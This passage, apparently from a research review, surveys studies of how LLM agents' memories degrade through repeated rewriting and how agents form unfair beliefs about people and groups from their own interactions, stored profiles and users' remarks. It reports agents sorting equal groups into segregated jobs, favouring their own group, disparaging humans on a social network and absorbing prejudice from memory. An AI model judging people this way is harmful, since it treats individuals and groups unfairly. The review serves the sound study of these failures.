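| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

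All four models improved and then declined, with peaks between steps 32 and 128, though Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting score. Some decline from the peak would occur by chance, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. GPT-5.5's drop of six puzzles is weak evidence of a real decline. The drops of 11 puzzles for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to chance.

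Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the researchers ruled out the explanation that long prompts confuse the models. They also searched automatically for a solver prompt that would work better with a damaged memory, which raised accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 percent. The winning prompt included an instruction to treat the stored lesson as a "tentative hint" and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

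### What the episodes still contained

If rewriting causes the damage, keeping the original episodes unchanged should avoid it. On the puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6 percent without memory, 43.2 percent with lessons it had revised after each of 400 examples, and 76.6 percent with the original solutions in its context window.

A text-based game of household chores gave a similar result. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 52 percent of tasks without memory, between 57 and 75 percent with three methods that distil lessons, and 91 percent with logs of past attempts. A model had condensed each log once, but no model had then merged the logs or rewritten the condensed versions. This suggests that summarizing each episode once can be harmless even when repeated merging is not. But on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with one type of distilled lesson than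 with any selection of logs.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the update procedure one at a time. When the model could add and delete lessons but not edit them, accuracy rose from 43 to 64 percent. When it could only add lessons, hiding the old ones while it wrote new ones raised accuracy from 50 to 70 percent. The old lessons had apparently biased how the model read new solutions, although hiding them did not help when it read eight solutions at a time. Even the best variant stayed below 76.6 percent, so some information was already lost the first time the model summarized it.

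The bias from old notes may be the more worrying result for Dana. A model that reads April's reports alongside the note "Dana struggles with deadlines" might record a report that arrived an hour early as another deadline nearly missed. Deleting beliefs helped in these tests, although the model can infer a deleted belief again from what remains.

### Three ways to spoil a lesson

Zhang and colleagues trace the damage to three mechanisms, one of which is wrong grouping. Before a model generalizes over episodes, it must decide which of them belong together. When the model managed its own store of examples, it took 71 rounds to keep some from all six puzzle families. When it had to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged different families. One lesson about frames acquired an extra step of matching shapes across the frame and recolouring them, a combination that none of the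 families used. An office assistant could similarly group a report that was late because of an illness with one that was late because a client sent the figures late, and conclude that Dana has a problem with deadlines.

Rewriting can also drop the conditions under which a lesson holds, which is closer to the example of Dana's March reports. In the household game, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. Over a series of 15 science tasks, overgeneralized entries accumulated about five times as fast in a memory carried from task to task as in one built afresh for each task. This comparison relies on a model's labels of the entries.

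After ten rounds with the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4's memory in one run held a single lesson: treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out everything inside. This procedure was right for one type of puzzle, but the entry did not include when to use it. On a new puzzle that only required erasing the objects of one colour, GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right without the lesson and none with it. With the lesson, it looked for a frame, found nothing to keep and returned an empty grid.

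The remaining mechanism is overfitting to a narrow stream of inputs. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles from one family, its accuracy held up on exact repeats but fell sharply on simple variations. An assistant that sees Dana's work only at the end of each quarter, when everyone is rushed, would also have a narrow stream of inputs.

Rewriting can also add false lessons. In a 200-puzzle run, the researchers included failed attempts in the hope that the model would discard bad lessons. The model instead treated a fragment that recurred in the failed programs as an intentional rule. Two of the five final lessons described this rule, which applied to none of the puzzles.

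### How often does one update go wrong?

The calculation about the qualifier needs an error rate for single updates. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMem*, measured something close to it. They compared the memory before and after each update with the text the model had just read, and had GPT-4o-mini count errors serious enough to harm later answers. Their own system, a small model trained to edit memory, had these rates:

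| Error | Share of updates | Best rival (calculated from the reported reduction) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: key information in the new text is missing | 8.08% | about 13.5% |
| Corruption: a supported fact is changed or mixed up | 0.14% | about 0.7% |
| Hallucination: an unsupported fact appears | 0.01% | about 0.02% |

In one example, a rival system corrupted a source's account of a church's mosaics. According to the source, the mosaics had not survived, and an abbot later left a description. In the stored note, the abbot described mosaics that covered the walls and dome.

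Omissions are by far the most common error, but here they concern new text that was not properly added to the memory. Removing the illness from an existing note would more likely count as corruption. With a serious corruption rate of 0.14 percent per update, a memory would go through twenty updates without one about 97 percent of the time, far better than the invented 12 percent. That is encouraging, but the judge's instructions allowed concise summaries and did not penalize the loss of nonessential details, and it is unclear whether the judge would have treated the illness as essential. Much of the text also consisted of encyclopedia passages and labelled examples, where dates and names matter more than excuses such as an illness.

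On a separate benchmark of long dialogues with 20 users, TrustMem handled 47 percent of the required memory updates correctly, missed 49 percent, and hallucinated in about half a percent. An old note can therefore be wrong because the model never added new information, even if the note's wording is intact.

The training method works on individual updates because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal which of many updates caused it. It has four steps:

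1. The model in training produces eight alternative sets of edits for the same new text and the same existing memory. It can write, revise or prune entries.
2. A second model, which does not change during training, scores each result for coverage of the new text, preservation of valid old entries and faithfulness to the evidence.
3. If the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.15, training makes the best set of edits more likely and the worst less likely.
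4. The model also earns rewards for correct answers to later questions, for keeping the memory compact and for making valid edits.

Removing the second model's scores lowered average performance on the validation tasks from 66.3 to 58.7, so the scores helped with ordinary usefulness as well as accuracy.

### What survives a game of telephone

Since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932, psychologists have used transmission chains to study what a text turns into after many retellings. In these chains, each person retells the previous person's version, as in the game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

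The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, values toward which texts move from different starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line:

value at the end of the chain = I + s · value at the start

If s lies between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on I / (1 − s), and the strength of the pull is 1 − s. Suppose, for example, that the measured property is length, I is 300 characters, and s is 0.4. After one chain, a text of 1,000 characters would become 700 characters long, and a text of 200 would become 380. Further chains would bring both closer to 500.

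Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Texts grew longer with some models and shorter with others. Rephrasing changed texts less than the open-ended tasks did, and results after one step often did not predict results after many. A developer who finds one rewrite of a note acceptable therefore knows little about what the fiftieth will be like. The instruction probably matters too, because merging duplicates resembles rephrasing, while asking a model for new insights leaves it freer to change the meaning.

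These measures don't show whether the content stayed true. Perez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in which a model's retellings, like people's, favoured gender-stereotypical, negative, social and threat-related information. This is consistent with the fall in toxicity, because tone and content can change separately. A much-rewritten note might say "Dana could use some support with deadlines", which is kinder than "Dana is unreliable" but still leaves out what happened in March. Unlike a chain of retellings, though, an agent's memory receives new episodes, which may correct a note or reinforce it.

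### From puzzles to people

Most of this evidence concerns lessons about tasks. A note about Dana is rewritten in the same way, with the model reading its own last version and choosing what to group together and which details to keep. Details could be lost more slowly or more quickly than in task lessons. A family illness is a familiar explanation for a late report, whereas the condition in a grid puzzle is arbitrary and perhaps easier to drop. But a bad puzzle lesson produces a wrong grid that a program can detect, while an unfair note about Dana may never produce a visible failure.

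*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four memory systems keep the condition in statements that someone does something only in certain circumstances. One invented character, Captain Aurelio, recites a proverb only when someone offers him black tea. The stored notes mentioned the ritual and linked it to a cup, but left out the tea and the word "only". When asked whether he would recite the proverb after being offered biscuits, the model answered "Maybe". Giving the memory systems stronger models did not help overall. *MemFail* tested a single write, so its results describe the first stored note, not what later rewrites do to it.

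*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) followed memories through 50 simulated sessions, including some about a user's budget, diet and schedule. Two systems that kept rewriting a summary lost between 22 and 97 percent of the facts by the end, depending on the system and the model. Systems that stored the original text lost none. Another system, in which the model managed its own notes, lost 76 percent with the older GPT-4o-mini but only 9 percent with GPT-6-luna and 1 percent with Claude Haiku 5.5. Repeated updating can therefore preserve facts well with a capable model and a suitable design. Traits may be harder to preserve than facts such as a budget figure, because a trait can stay in the notes without the details of when it applies.

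The closest test of repeated updates to beliefs about people is a pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026). Twelve models updated a user profile over eight rounds. In nine of them, the number of inferred attributes grew roughly linearly, typically by 5 to 15 per round. The five that accumulated attributes fastest removed at most 5 percent of their earlier inferences, while two others removed 70 to 82 percent. The pilot used only two invented users, and the prompt told the models to preserve existing attributes, which may partly explain the low removal rates. The pilot counted attributes but did not measure whether the conditions attached to them were kept.

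None of these studies tracked a qualified statement about a person through many rewrites and counted how often the qualifier remained, so the figure that should replace 0.9 is unknown.

### Why not keep everything?

Generalizing from episodes often helps at first. On a simulated shopping site, lessons from eight examples raised the success rate from 20 to 64 percent, but with 128 examples the rate was back at 20 percent. GLM 5.2 doubled its puzzle score, then lost the gain. Raw logs also grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that keeping them can't be the long-term answer.

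Even when an agent keeps the original text, it may not find the right part. In the 50-session simulation by Zhu, Ro and colleagues, an agent that ran a plain search over the full history lost no facts. But with GPT-6-luna, accuracy on facts that were still stored fell by 37 points as similar entries accumulated, and the agent gave outdated values for 54 percent of the details that had changed. An assistant with three years of office email would have this problem with Dana's reports even if it never rewrote them.

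Rewriting less often is a partial remedy. When GPT-5.4 updated its summary after every 32 puzzle solutions, its final accuracy was 59 percent, compared with 43 percent when it updated after each one. It reached 77 percent when it used the solutions themselves instead of a summary. Dana's twelve reports are few enough to reread at each update, and changing "nine of twelve on time" to "ten of thirteen" takes only arithmetic.

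## How do agents form stereotypes about groups from their own interactions?

Even a flawless record of Dana's reports covers only the reports assigned to Dana. When the assistant assigns the work, its current beliefs about people affect what it learns about them next. An agent that assigns work this way can form a false belief about a whole group even if its summaries are accurate, its training data contained no prejudice against the group, and the groups do not differ.

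### Exploring and exploiting

An agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs faces a trade-off. It can exploit the option with the best record so far, or explore one it knows less about, which might turn out better or might waste a turn. Researchers study this trade-off with the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to play a machine to learn how often it pays.

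Suppose the office assistant decides which of two departments writes each urgent report. Both meet the deadline 70 percent of the time, but the assistant doesn't know this. It tries each department once, then always picks the one with the higher average.

| First two reports | Probability | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|---|
| Both on time | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Stays with one department until it is late, then goes back to the other |
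| One on time, one late | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | Never tries the late department again |
| Both late | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Gives all further work to whichever department is on time first |

In the 42 percent of runs where only one department is late on its first trial, that department's average stays at zero. The other department's average can't fall to zero because it already includes a success. In 51 percent of all runs, including those where both departments were late at first, the assistant ends up treating an equally good department as hopeless.

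The assistant gets 70 percent of its reports on time whichever department it uses, so its results never give it a reason to reconsider this mistake. The mistake hurts the department that gets no more urgent work.

Few real agents would be this hasty. If the assistant first tried each department ten times, the chance of a given department failing every time would be about six in a million. But even much better strategies have a milder version of the problem.

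### A good strategy that misjudges groups

In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) studied Thompson sampling, a strategy that performs provably well in the long run. The agent represents what it knows about each group as a Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose expected success rate is α / (α + β). Every group starts at Beta(1, 1), an expected success rate of 50 percent. A success adds one to α and a failure adds one to β. In each round, the agent draws a random value from every group's distribution and picks the group with the highest draw, so it can still pick a group it has little experience with.

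With four groups, three of them untried, the rule gives these probabilities for choosing the remaining group again:

| Record of the group tried so far | Its expected success rate | Chance of choosing it next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% |
| One success | 67% | 40% |
| Two successes | 75% | 50% |
| Ten successes | 92% | 79% |
| One failure | 33% | 10% |

The agent's estimated success rate for each untried group remains at 50 percent. In the main simulation every group succeeded 90 percent of the time, so the agent underestimated the groups it hadn't tried. Each success with its favourite group made it less likely to try the others and correct its estimates. Over 50 simulated games of 40 rounds each, the agent dealt mostly with one group and rated it above the others. An agent that chose at random dealt with all four groups equally and judged them more accurately.

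When the groups differed, with success rates of 10, 30, 50 and 90 percent, Thompson sampling favoured the best group and estimated most of the rates well. The errors arose when every group had a high success rate, because an agent trying to maximize successes then has little reason to explore other groups.

Bai and colleagues then ran two online experiments with 2,404 people. Players visited a fictional place, Toma City, with four invented groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, they chose one person to help with a small business and earned a point, worth one cent, if that person helped. Afterwards they estimated how often each group would help and rated its warmth and competence. As in the simulation, people chose unevenly and formed different impressions of equal groups. The experiments show that exploration alone can create a stereotype, but not how many real stereotypes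 began this way.

In a follow-up, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), the same three researchers had participants fill jobs. Participants who had seen a Tufa succeed as a doctor and a Weki succeed as a janitor tended to repeat those choices, and later rated the Tufa as warmer and more competent. The participants belonged to none of the groups, and the groups were the same size, so neither loyalty to one's own group nor the rarity of a minority could explain the result.

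### Language models in Toma City

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the hiring game to language models. A model acted as a consultant to the mayor and filled 40 vacancies, each time choosing among applicants from different groups, one per group. The 20 possible jobs fell into four classes based on how warm and competent people generally see them as being. Doctors and teachers, for example, are seen as both, while janitors and cashiers are seen as neither. The model learned immediately whether each hire was a good fit, and 90 percent were, regardless of group or job. The whole game stayed in the conversation, so the model had a complete history of its hires and needed no summary.

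The main measure, the stratification index, shows how far each group ends up in its own class of jobs:

SI = average over games of [H(U) − average over groups of H(p)]

Here p is the way one group's hires divide among the four job classes, U is an even division, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a division is. An even division has an entropy of 2 bits, so SI is 0 when every group's hires are spread evenly and 2 when each group works in a single class. The index measures segregation but not exclusion. A model that gave all 40 jobs to the Tufa would spread them over every class and still score 0.

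| Decision-maker | SI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which chance rarely spreads evenly. If each group had one main class of jobs and the rest of its hires were spread evenly over the other classes, the human score would correspond to about three quarters of a group's hires falling in its main class, and the models' average score to about nine tenths.

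Newer and larger models in each family sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's sorting score was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, whose assignments were about as mixed as random ones. The models that did best on BBQ, a standard test of social bias made up of separate questions, tended to do worst here. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw more precise conclusions from past results, and so settle sooner on whatever seems to work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not have continued.

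The sorting also appeared when models placed refugees in cities (an average SI of 1.13) or conscripts in military branches (1.26), with no points to earn. The models' beliefs were no more accurate when the groups had different success rates, with each group succeeding 90 percent of the time at one class of jobs and 75 to 85 percent at the others. After 40 hires, the models named the right group for a job 26 percent of the time, about chance. This is weak evidence of poor exploration, however, because 40 hires spread over 16 combinations of group and job class leave two or three observations per combination, too few for anyone to detect such differences. The models did no better with 80 hires, but they would still have had only about five observations per combination.

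### Which remedies worked?

Wu and colleagues tried many changes to the game:

| Change | Effect on sorting |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | Slightly less in most models, often within the range of chance |
| More randomness in the model's output | No reliable change in three of four models |
| Success rate lowered from 90% to 10% | Less, but most models stayed above random assignment |
| Applicants' age and education added | SI fell by 0.70 on average |
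| Applicants' hair colour and tattoos added | SI fell by 0.42 on average |
| Instructions or stated values about fairness | Sometimes less |
| A bonus for variety | Below random assignment in almost all cases |

Rare success helps because repeated failure can lead a model to try somebody else. Wu and colleagues also tested more realistic success rates, which they got by asking GPT-4o what share of people could succeed at each job. The answers ranged from 6 to 87 percent. With these rates, GPT-4o sorted the groups clearly again, with an SI of 0.82 when it answered directly.

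Facts about the applicants help in a different way, because the model can attribute a success to them instead of to the group. Relevant facts helped more than irrelevant ones, although Claude and Gemini models still scored around 0.7 with both age and education available. This is a practical reason for an office assistant to keep details such as the family illness in Dana's file. Without them, the department might be the only explanation left for a late report.

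#### Why did a bonus do more than a request to be fair?

One version of the prompt told models, "Try to be fair in your decisions." Others described the city as valuing diversity or the model as valuing equality. In the most successful version, the mayor paid extra for variety. Each hire earned one point if it was a good fit, plus a bonus of

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in that class of jobs).

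Suppose three Tufa have already succeeded in doctor-type jobs and the model has not yet tried a Weki in one. The counting rule used in Thompson sampling gives expected success rates of 80 percent for the Tufa and 50 percent for the Weki, so another Tufa looks better. The bonus raises the value of choosing a Tufa to 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 points and a Weki to 0.50 + 1 = 1.50. The less familiar group is then the better choice, even if the model's only goal is to earn points.

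Asking a model to be fair doesn't change the original comparison of 0.80 against 0.50. The model can also take fairness to mean hiring whoever has the best record. This would be unfair only because the records are so uneven, and the request doesn't include an instruction to even them out. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation, that models follow a value better when the incentive to do so is concrete and measurable.

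The bonus was also large. Over a full game, dividing each class of jobs as evenly as possible would earn about 27 bonus points, compared with about 12 for giving each class to a single group. Either policy would produce about 36 good hires. Because the bonus rewards the even division that SI measures, a low SI score shows that the models followed the incentive, but not that they learned the groups were equal.

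Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus lowered the success rate when each group really was suited to a class of jobs, because it steered models away from good matches. A manager who doesn't know whether the groups differ can't be sure whether the bonus will help. A limited number of trial assignments might lower the success rate less than a permanent bonus, but the researchers did not test this.

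### A simulated workplace

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated an office where agents worked, talked and assessed one another, whereas in Toma City a single decision-maker judged strangers who never spoke. The agents had numbers for names and identical instructions. Every task, from data science to janitorial work, had an 80 percent chance of success no matter which agent did it. In some experiments, software assigned tasks at random throughout. In others, an agent acting as boss took over after a while and assigned tasks based on everything that had happened.

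The agents nonetheless concluded that particular colleagues suited particular jobs. One index of specialization multiplies the strongest job category's share by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. With four categories, it ranges from 0.35 for an even spread to 1.39 for complete specialization. It averaged about 0.7 under random assignment and 0.9 under the boss, which would put the strongest category's share at roughly 50 and 65 percent.

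Under random assignment, agents don't choose what evidence they see, so poor exploration can't explain the 0.7. They may have read too much into a few successes or repeated each other's opinions. Poor exploration is a more plausible explanation for the increase under the boss, because an agent given only janitorial work has no chance to show other abilities. Most of these beliefs were about individual agents who belonged to no group, so they resemble the note about Dana more than a belief about the Weki. Guo and Xu also report halo effects and confirmation bias, but they identified these partly by having a language model read the logs.

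### Did the models copy these biases from training data?

Guo and Xu call the stereotypes emergent, and Wu and colleagues call them novel. They have a good argument that the models did not copy the specific beliefs from training. If training had taught a model that Wekis make good janitors, the model should send Wekis to janitorial jobs in every game. Wu and colleagues found that the assignments varied from game to game about as much as people's did. In the simulated office, too, agents were strongly linked to particular jobs within one run, but these links averaged out across runs.

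Wu and colleagues also replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and chose jobs that people stereotypically associate with them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the applicants by group into jobs about as strongly as before, but the assignments varied much less from game to game. Guo and Xu likewise found consistent links to jobs after giving agents names, ages and descriptions of their appearance. In these versions, the models were probably drawing heavily on associations from their training data.

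The evidence is less clear for Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly. With the invented groups, its assignments were the most consistent across games of any leading model's. In a separate check, each model filled single vacancies with no earlier results to learn from. Claude's SI over 400 such choices was 0.23. Wu and colleagues regard this as low because random assignment scored 0.25 in the 40-round game, but random assignment would score only about 0.02 over 400 choices, where chance has much less effect. Claude may therefore have started with some leanings, perhaps from the sound of the names.

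#### The label and the history

An agent could also learn a general habit in training, such as favouring anyone described as a member of its own group, and apply it to groups it has never heard of. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separated the effect of a group's label from that of what an agent has seen its members do. Chen assigned eight agents arbitrarily to groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, the agents divided points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Chen then had each agent make separate decisions, showing or withholding the labels and the log of earlier rounds.

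Favouritism is the number of points, out of ten, that an agent gives a member of its own group minus the number it gives the outsider. The label effect is the favouritism that the label adds when the agent has no history, and the history effect is the further favouritism that the log adds. Chen measured these effects when the agent lost nothing by giving points and when it could keep points for itself.

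| Model | Label, free | History, free | Label, costly | History, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, the group label alone produced nearly all the favouritism in several models, so past interactions could add little. Earlier experiments with language models used this version, so they probably exaggerated the effect of the label alone. When giving had a cost, past interactions mattered more in most models. They also affected how agents treated newcomers who had a group label but no record, which suggests that the agents had formed a general belief about the group and applied it by default.

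Chen then wrote the histories instead of letting the agents generate them. When group members in the log treated everyone equally, the agents' favouritism fell to about zero. When members in the log favoured the other group, the agents did the same in all 15 OpenAI models. A fixed loyalty learned in training would not reverse this way. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behaviour they had observed.

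Agents can conform only once they have a pattern to follow. In the first round of a society, no agent has a history, but most models already favor their own group because of the label. This initial bias plausibly comes from training, since human writing contains a great deal about group loyalty. The agents then see one another acting on it. GPT-6 Astra fits this explanation because it lacked the initial bias. When agents produced their own history, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so its societies never developed a pattern to follow. It did respond strongly to a scripted history of polarized groups.

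"Emergent" therefore fairly describes which group ends up with which reputation, but training could still have inclined the models to treat a group label as informative and to do what others do. The models may even have read about Toma City, since Wu and colleagues reused the names from the published experiments.

The size of Chen's effects also depended on the prompt's wording. In GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting the prompt as plain prose eliminated the history effect, although nine stronger models showed a history effect under every wording. The even splits by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are encouraging, but they don't show that these models would explore well as hiring consultants, because a vacancy goes to one applicant and can't be split evenly the way ten points can.

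A person's own record could override their group's. When Chen made a member of the agent's group stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group. If Dana's department had a bad reputation, a capable assistant might still judge Dana fairly if it could see Dana's own reports, but a department that no longer gets urgent work doesn't produce such reports.

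### What agents post about humans

Agents on Moltbook, an open social network for AI agents, often discuss humans as a group. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) searched about 1.1 million posts for general claims about humans and used GPT-5.1 to classify them. Of 5,248 evaluative judgements, 68.5 percent concerned competence, and more than three quarters of those were negative, often describing humans as slow or unreliable. The search found general claims in only a small fraction of posts, so these figures don't show that most agents on the network look down on people. Observation alone also can't establish where the claims came from. An agent might be generalizing from its own work with people, repeating science fiction from its training data, imitating other posts or following instructions from a prejudiced owner. To separate these causes, researchers would have to vary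 what an agent has experienced and read while keeping the model and its instructions the same, and then check whether its treatment of people changes along with its posts.

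## How do stored profiles and borrowed prejudices change an agent's judgements?

An agent can also pick up a prejudice from the person it works for. If a manager complains about Dana's department while asking for help with a spreadsheet, the complaint may enter the agent's memory along with the question. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such remarks affect later decisions by keeping each model fixed and changing only the contents of its memory.

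A simulated user asked an agent 100 hard academic questions, one after another. In different runs, a second model (GPT-5-nano) rewrote 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the questions so that the user revealed a prejudice. Each rewrite kept the academic question but placed it in a story. The user might blame a bad experience on a group, express patronizing concern for its members, or mention a stereotype as if it were a known statistic. For prejudice against poor people, the instructions suggested having the user blame a missed deadline on "poor self-discipline".

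The agent saved every exchange and retrieved old ones during the conversation. After every 20 questions, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the agent on a benchmark of 3,776 decisions. During the test, the agent could read its memory but not add to it. The decisions covered race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. For each one, the agent gave a score from 0 to 100, such as for a person's likely salary or fit with a company's culture. Versions of a scenario kept the person's qualifications identical and changed only their group.

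The researchers ran the test with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 3.2 3B, and with the memory systems Mem0, LangMem and Letta.

### How much did the bias grow?

The researchers' measure, Generalized Bias Variance (GBV), is the spread of the groups' average scores:

GBV = √[ (1/K) · Σ (group's average score − mean of all the group averages)² ]

K is the number of groups. Despite its name, the GBV is a standard deviation, because the formula takes a square root. The models had considerable biases before any conversation. DeepSeek V3.1, for instance, gave average scores of 59.9 to people aged 62, 71.8 to people aged 35 and 80.8 to people aged 23. The mean is 70.8, the groups differ from it by −10.9, +1.0 and +9.9, and the GBV is 8.5.

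GBV does not show whether a bias favours or disadvantages a group. DeepSeek initially scored people with a physical disability more favourably (95) than people without one (86). If stories about lazy disabled employees had lowered the 95 to 86, the gap would have closed and GBV would have shown less bias.

The table shows how much the average GBV across the nine characteristics rose over 80 questions, 30 percent of which contained a prejudice. The last two columns are for tagging, a countermeasure in which another model checks the memories for bias.

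| Agent's model and memory system | No countermeasure | Tagging by Llama 3.2 3B | Tagging by DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +6.25 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.85 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +1.75 | +0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, LangMem | +2.43 | +2.55 | +1.10 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Letta | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

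With only two groups, a rise of 5.65 would mean that the gap between them had widened by 11.3 points out of 100. The same DeepSeek model became about three times as biased with the Mem0 memory system as with Letta. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly stable even at the highest rate of prejudice. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, absorbed less prejudice than the larger open models. Ma, Wang and colleagues attribute the closed models' stability to the companies' safety training, and suggest that the small model responds less to anything in its context. They didn't test either explanation. If the second is correct, the small model will probably respond less to useful memories too.

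In another experiment, the stories expressed only one kind of prejudice at a time. In 70 percent of the comparisons, bias rose on a characteristic that the stories did not target. Stories about unreliable poor people, for example, often went with lower scores for racial minorities. But even tiny rises counted, and chance alone would produce a rise about half the time, so the evidence that prejudice spreads to other characteristics is moderate. Stories about older workers often reduced the other biases. The researchers guess that these stories made the agent concentrate on speed and efficiency.

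The researchers deliberately put all this prejudice into the conversations. A user who slips a stereotype into three questions out of ten is unusual, so the results are weak evidence of how biased an agent becomes with an ordinary user.

### A fairness prompt and a tag

A standing instruction to disregard stereotypes and rely only on qualifications did little to curb the growth in bias, reducing it by 4 percent for DeepSeek and 15 percent for Claude 3 Haiku, both with LangMem. The researchers attribute this partly to the agents overcompensating by favouring marginalized groups, which also counts as bias under GBV.

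Their alternative, Dynamic Memory Tagging, uses a separate model with no memory of its own as an auditor. The auditor reads one stored fragment at a time and, if it finds possible bias, attaches a label with the type of bias, the direction of the distortion and a suggested correction. In one sample label, the auditor notes the assumption that mental flexibility declines with age and suggests treating experience as a counterweight to speed. The agent then reads the fragment and the label together. According to the paper's abstract, the auditor tags memories when the agent writes them, but according to its description of the method, the auditor inspects them on retrieval.

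With DeepSeek as the auditor, bias grew 43 to 55 percent less, but it still grew. Tagging by the small Llama model mostly failed and sometimes made matters worse. DeepSeek also had an easy task, because every planted story linked a group to a fault. A note such as "Dana struggles with deadlines" mentions no group, so nothing in it would prompt a fairness auditor to label it.

### The profile of a single mother

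A memory can distort judgement without prejudice. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding that psychologists developed for people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The correct answer is that he will most likely feel joy, but a model that has read a profile of its user may choose pride or relief.

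The researchers wrote 30 user profiles, each in an advantaged version with money and good connections and a disadvantaged version with neither. They removed nine of the 42 questions because some human reviewers thought the right answer might depend on a person's background. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
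|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Six models did significantly better for advantaged users than for disadvantaged ones, and Qwen2.5 7B did the reverse. For several models, having any profile at all had a larger effect than this inequality, which Fang and colleagues emphasize. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points when its memory held a rich user's profile, and less than three more when it held a poor user's.

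The questions were also about people other than the user, and facts about the user changed the model's predictions of what one of them, Kevin, would feel. Similarly, facts about a manager could affect how an assistant interprets an email from Dana.

When the researchers rewrote a second test as requests for advice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse advice to women and non-binary users than to men, while a small Qwen model did the opposite. The 15 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Training two very small models on 500 examples of ignoring an irrelevant profile narrowed the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users, but made both models slightly worse at following instructions.

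### Answering for the typical member of a group

A user's age or occupation is relevant to some questions, such as what the user is likely to value. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models (two Llama, three Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.1) predict how 1,000 real people answered 55 questions in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. The models made their predictions with or without a profile of each person listing details such as age, education and class.

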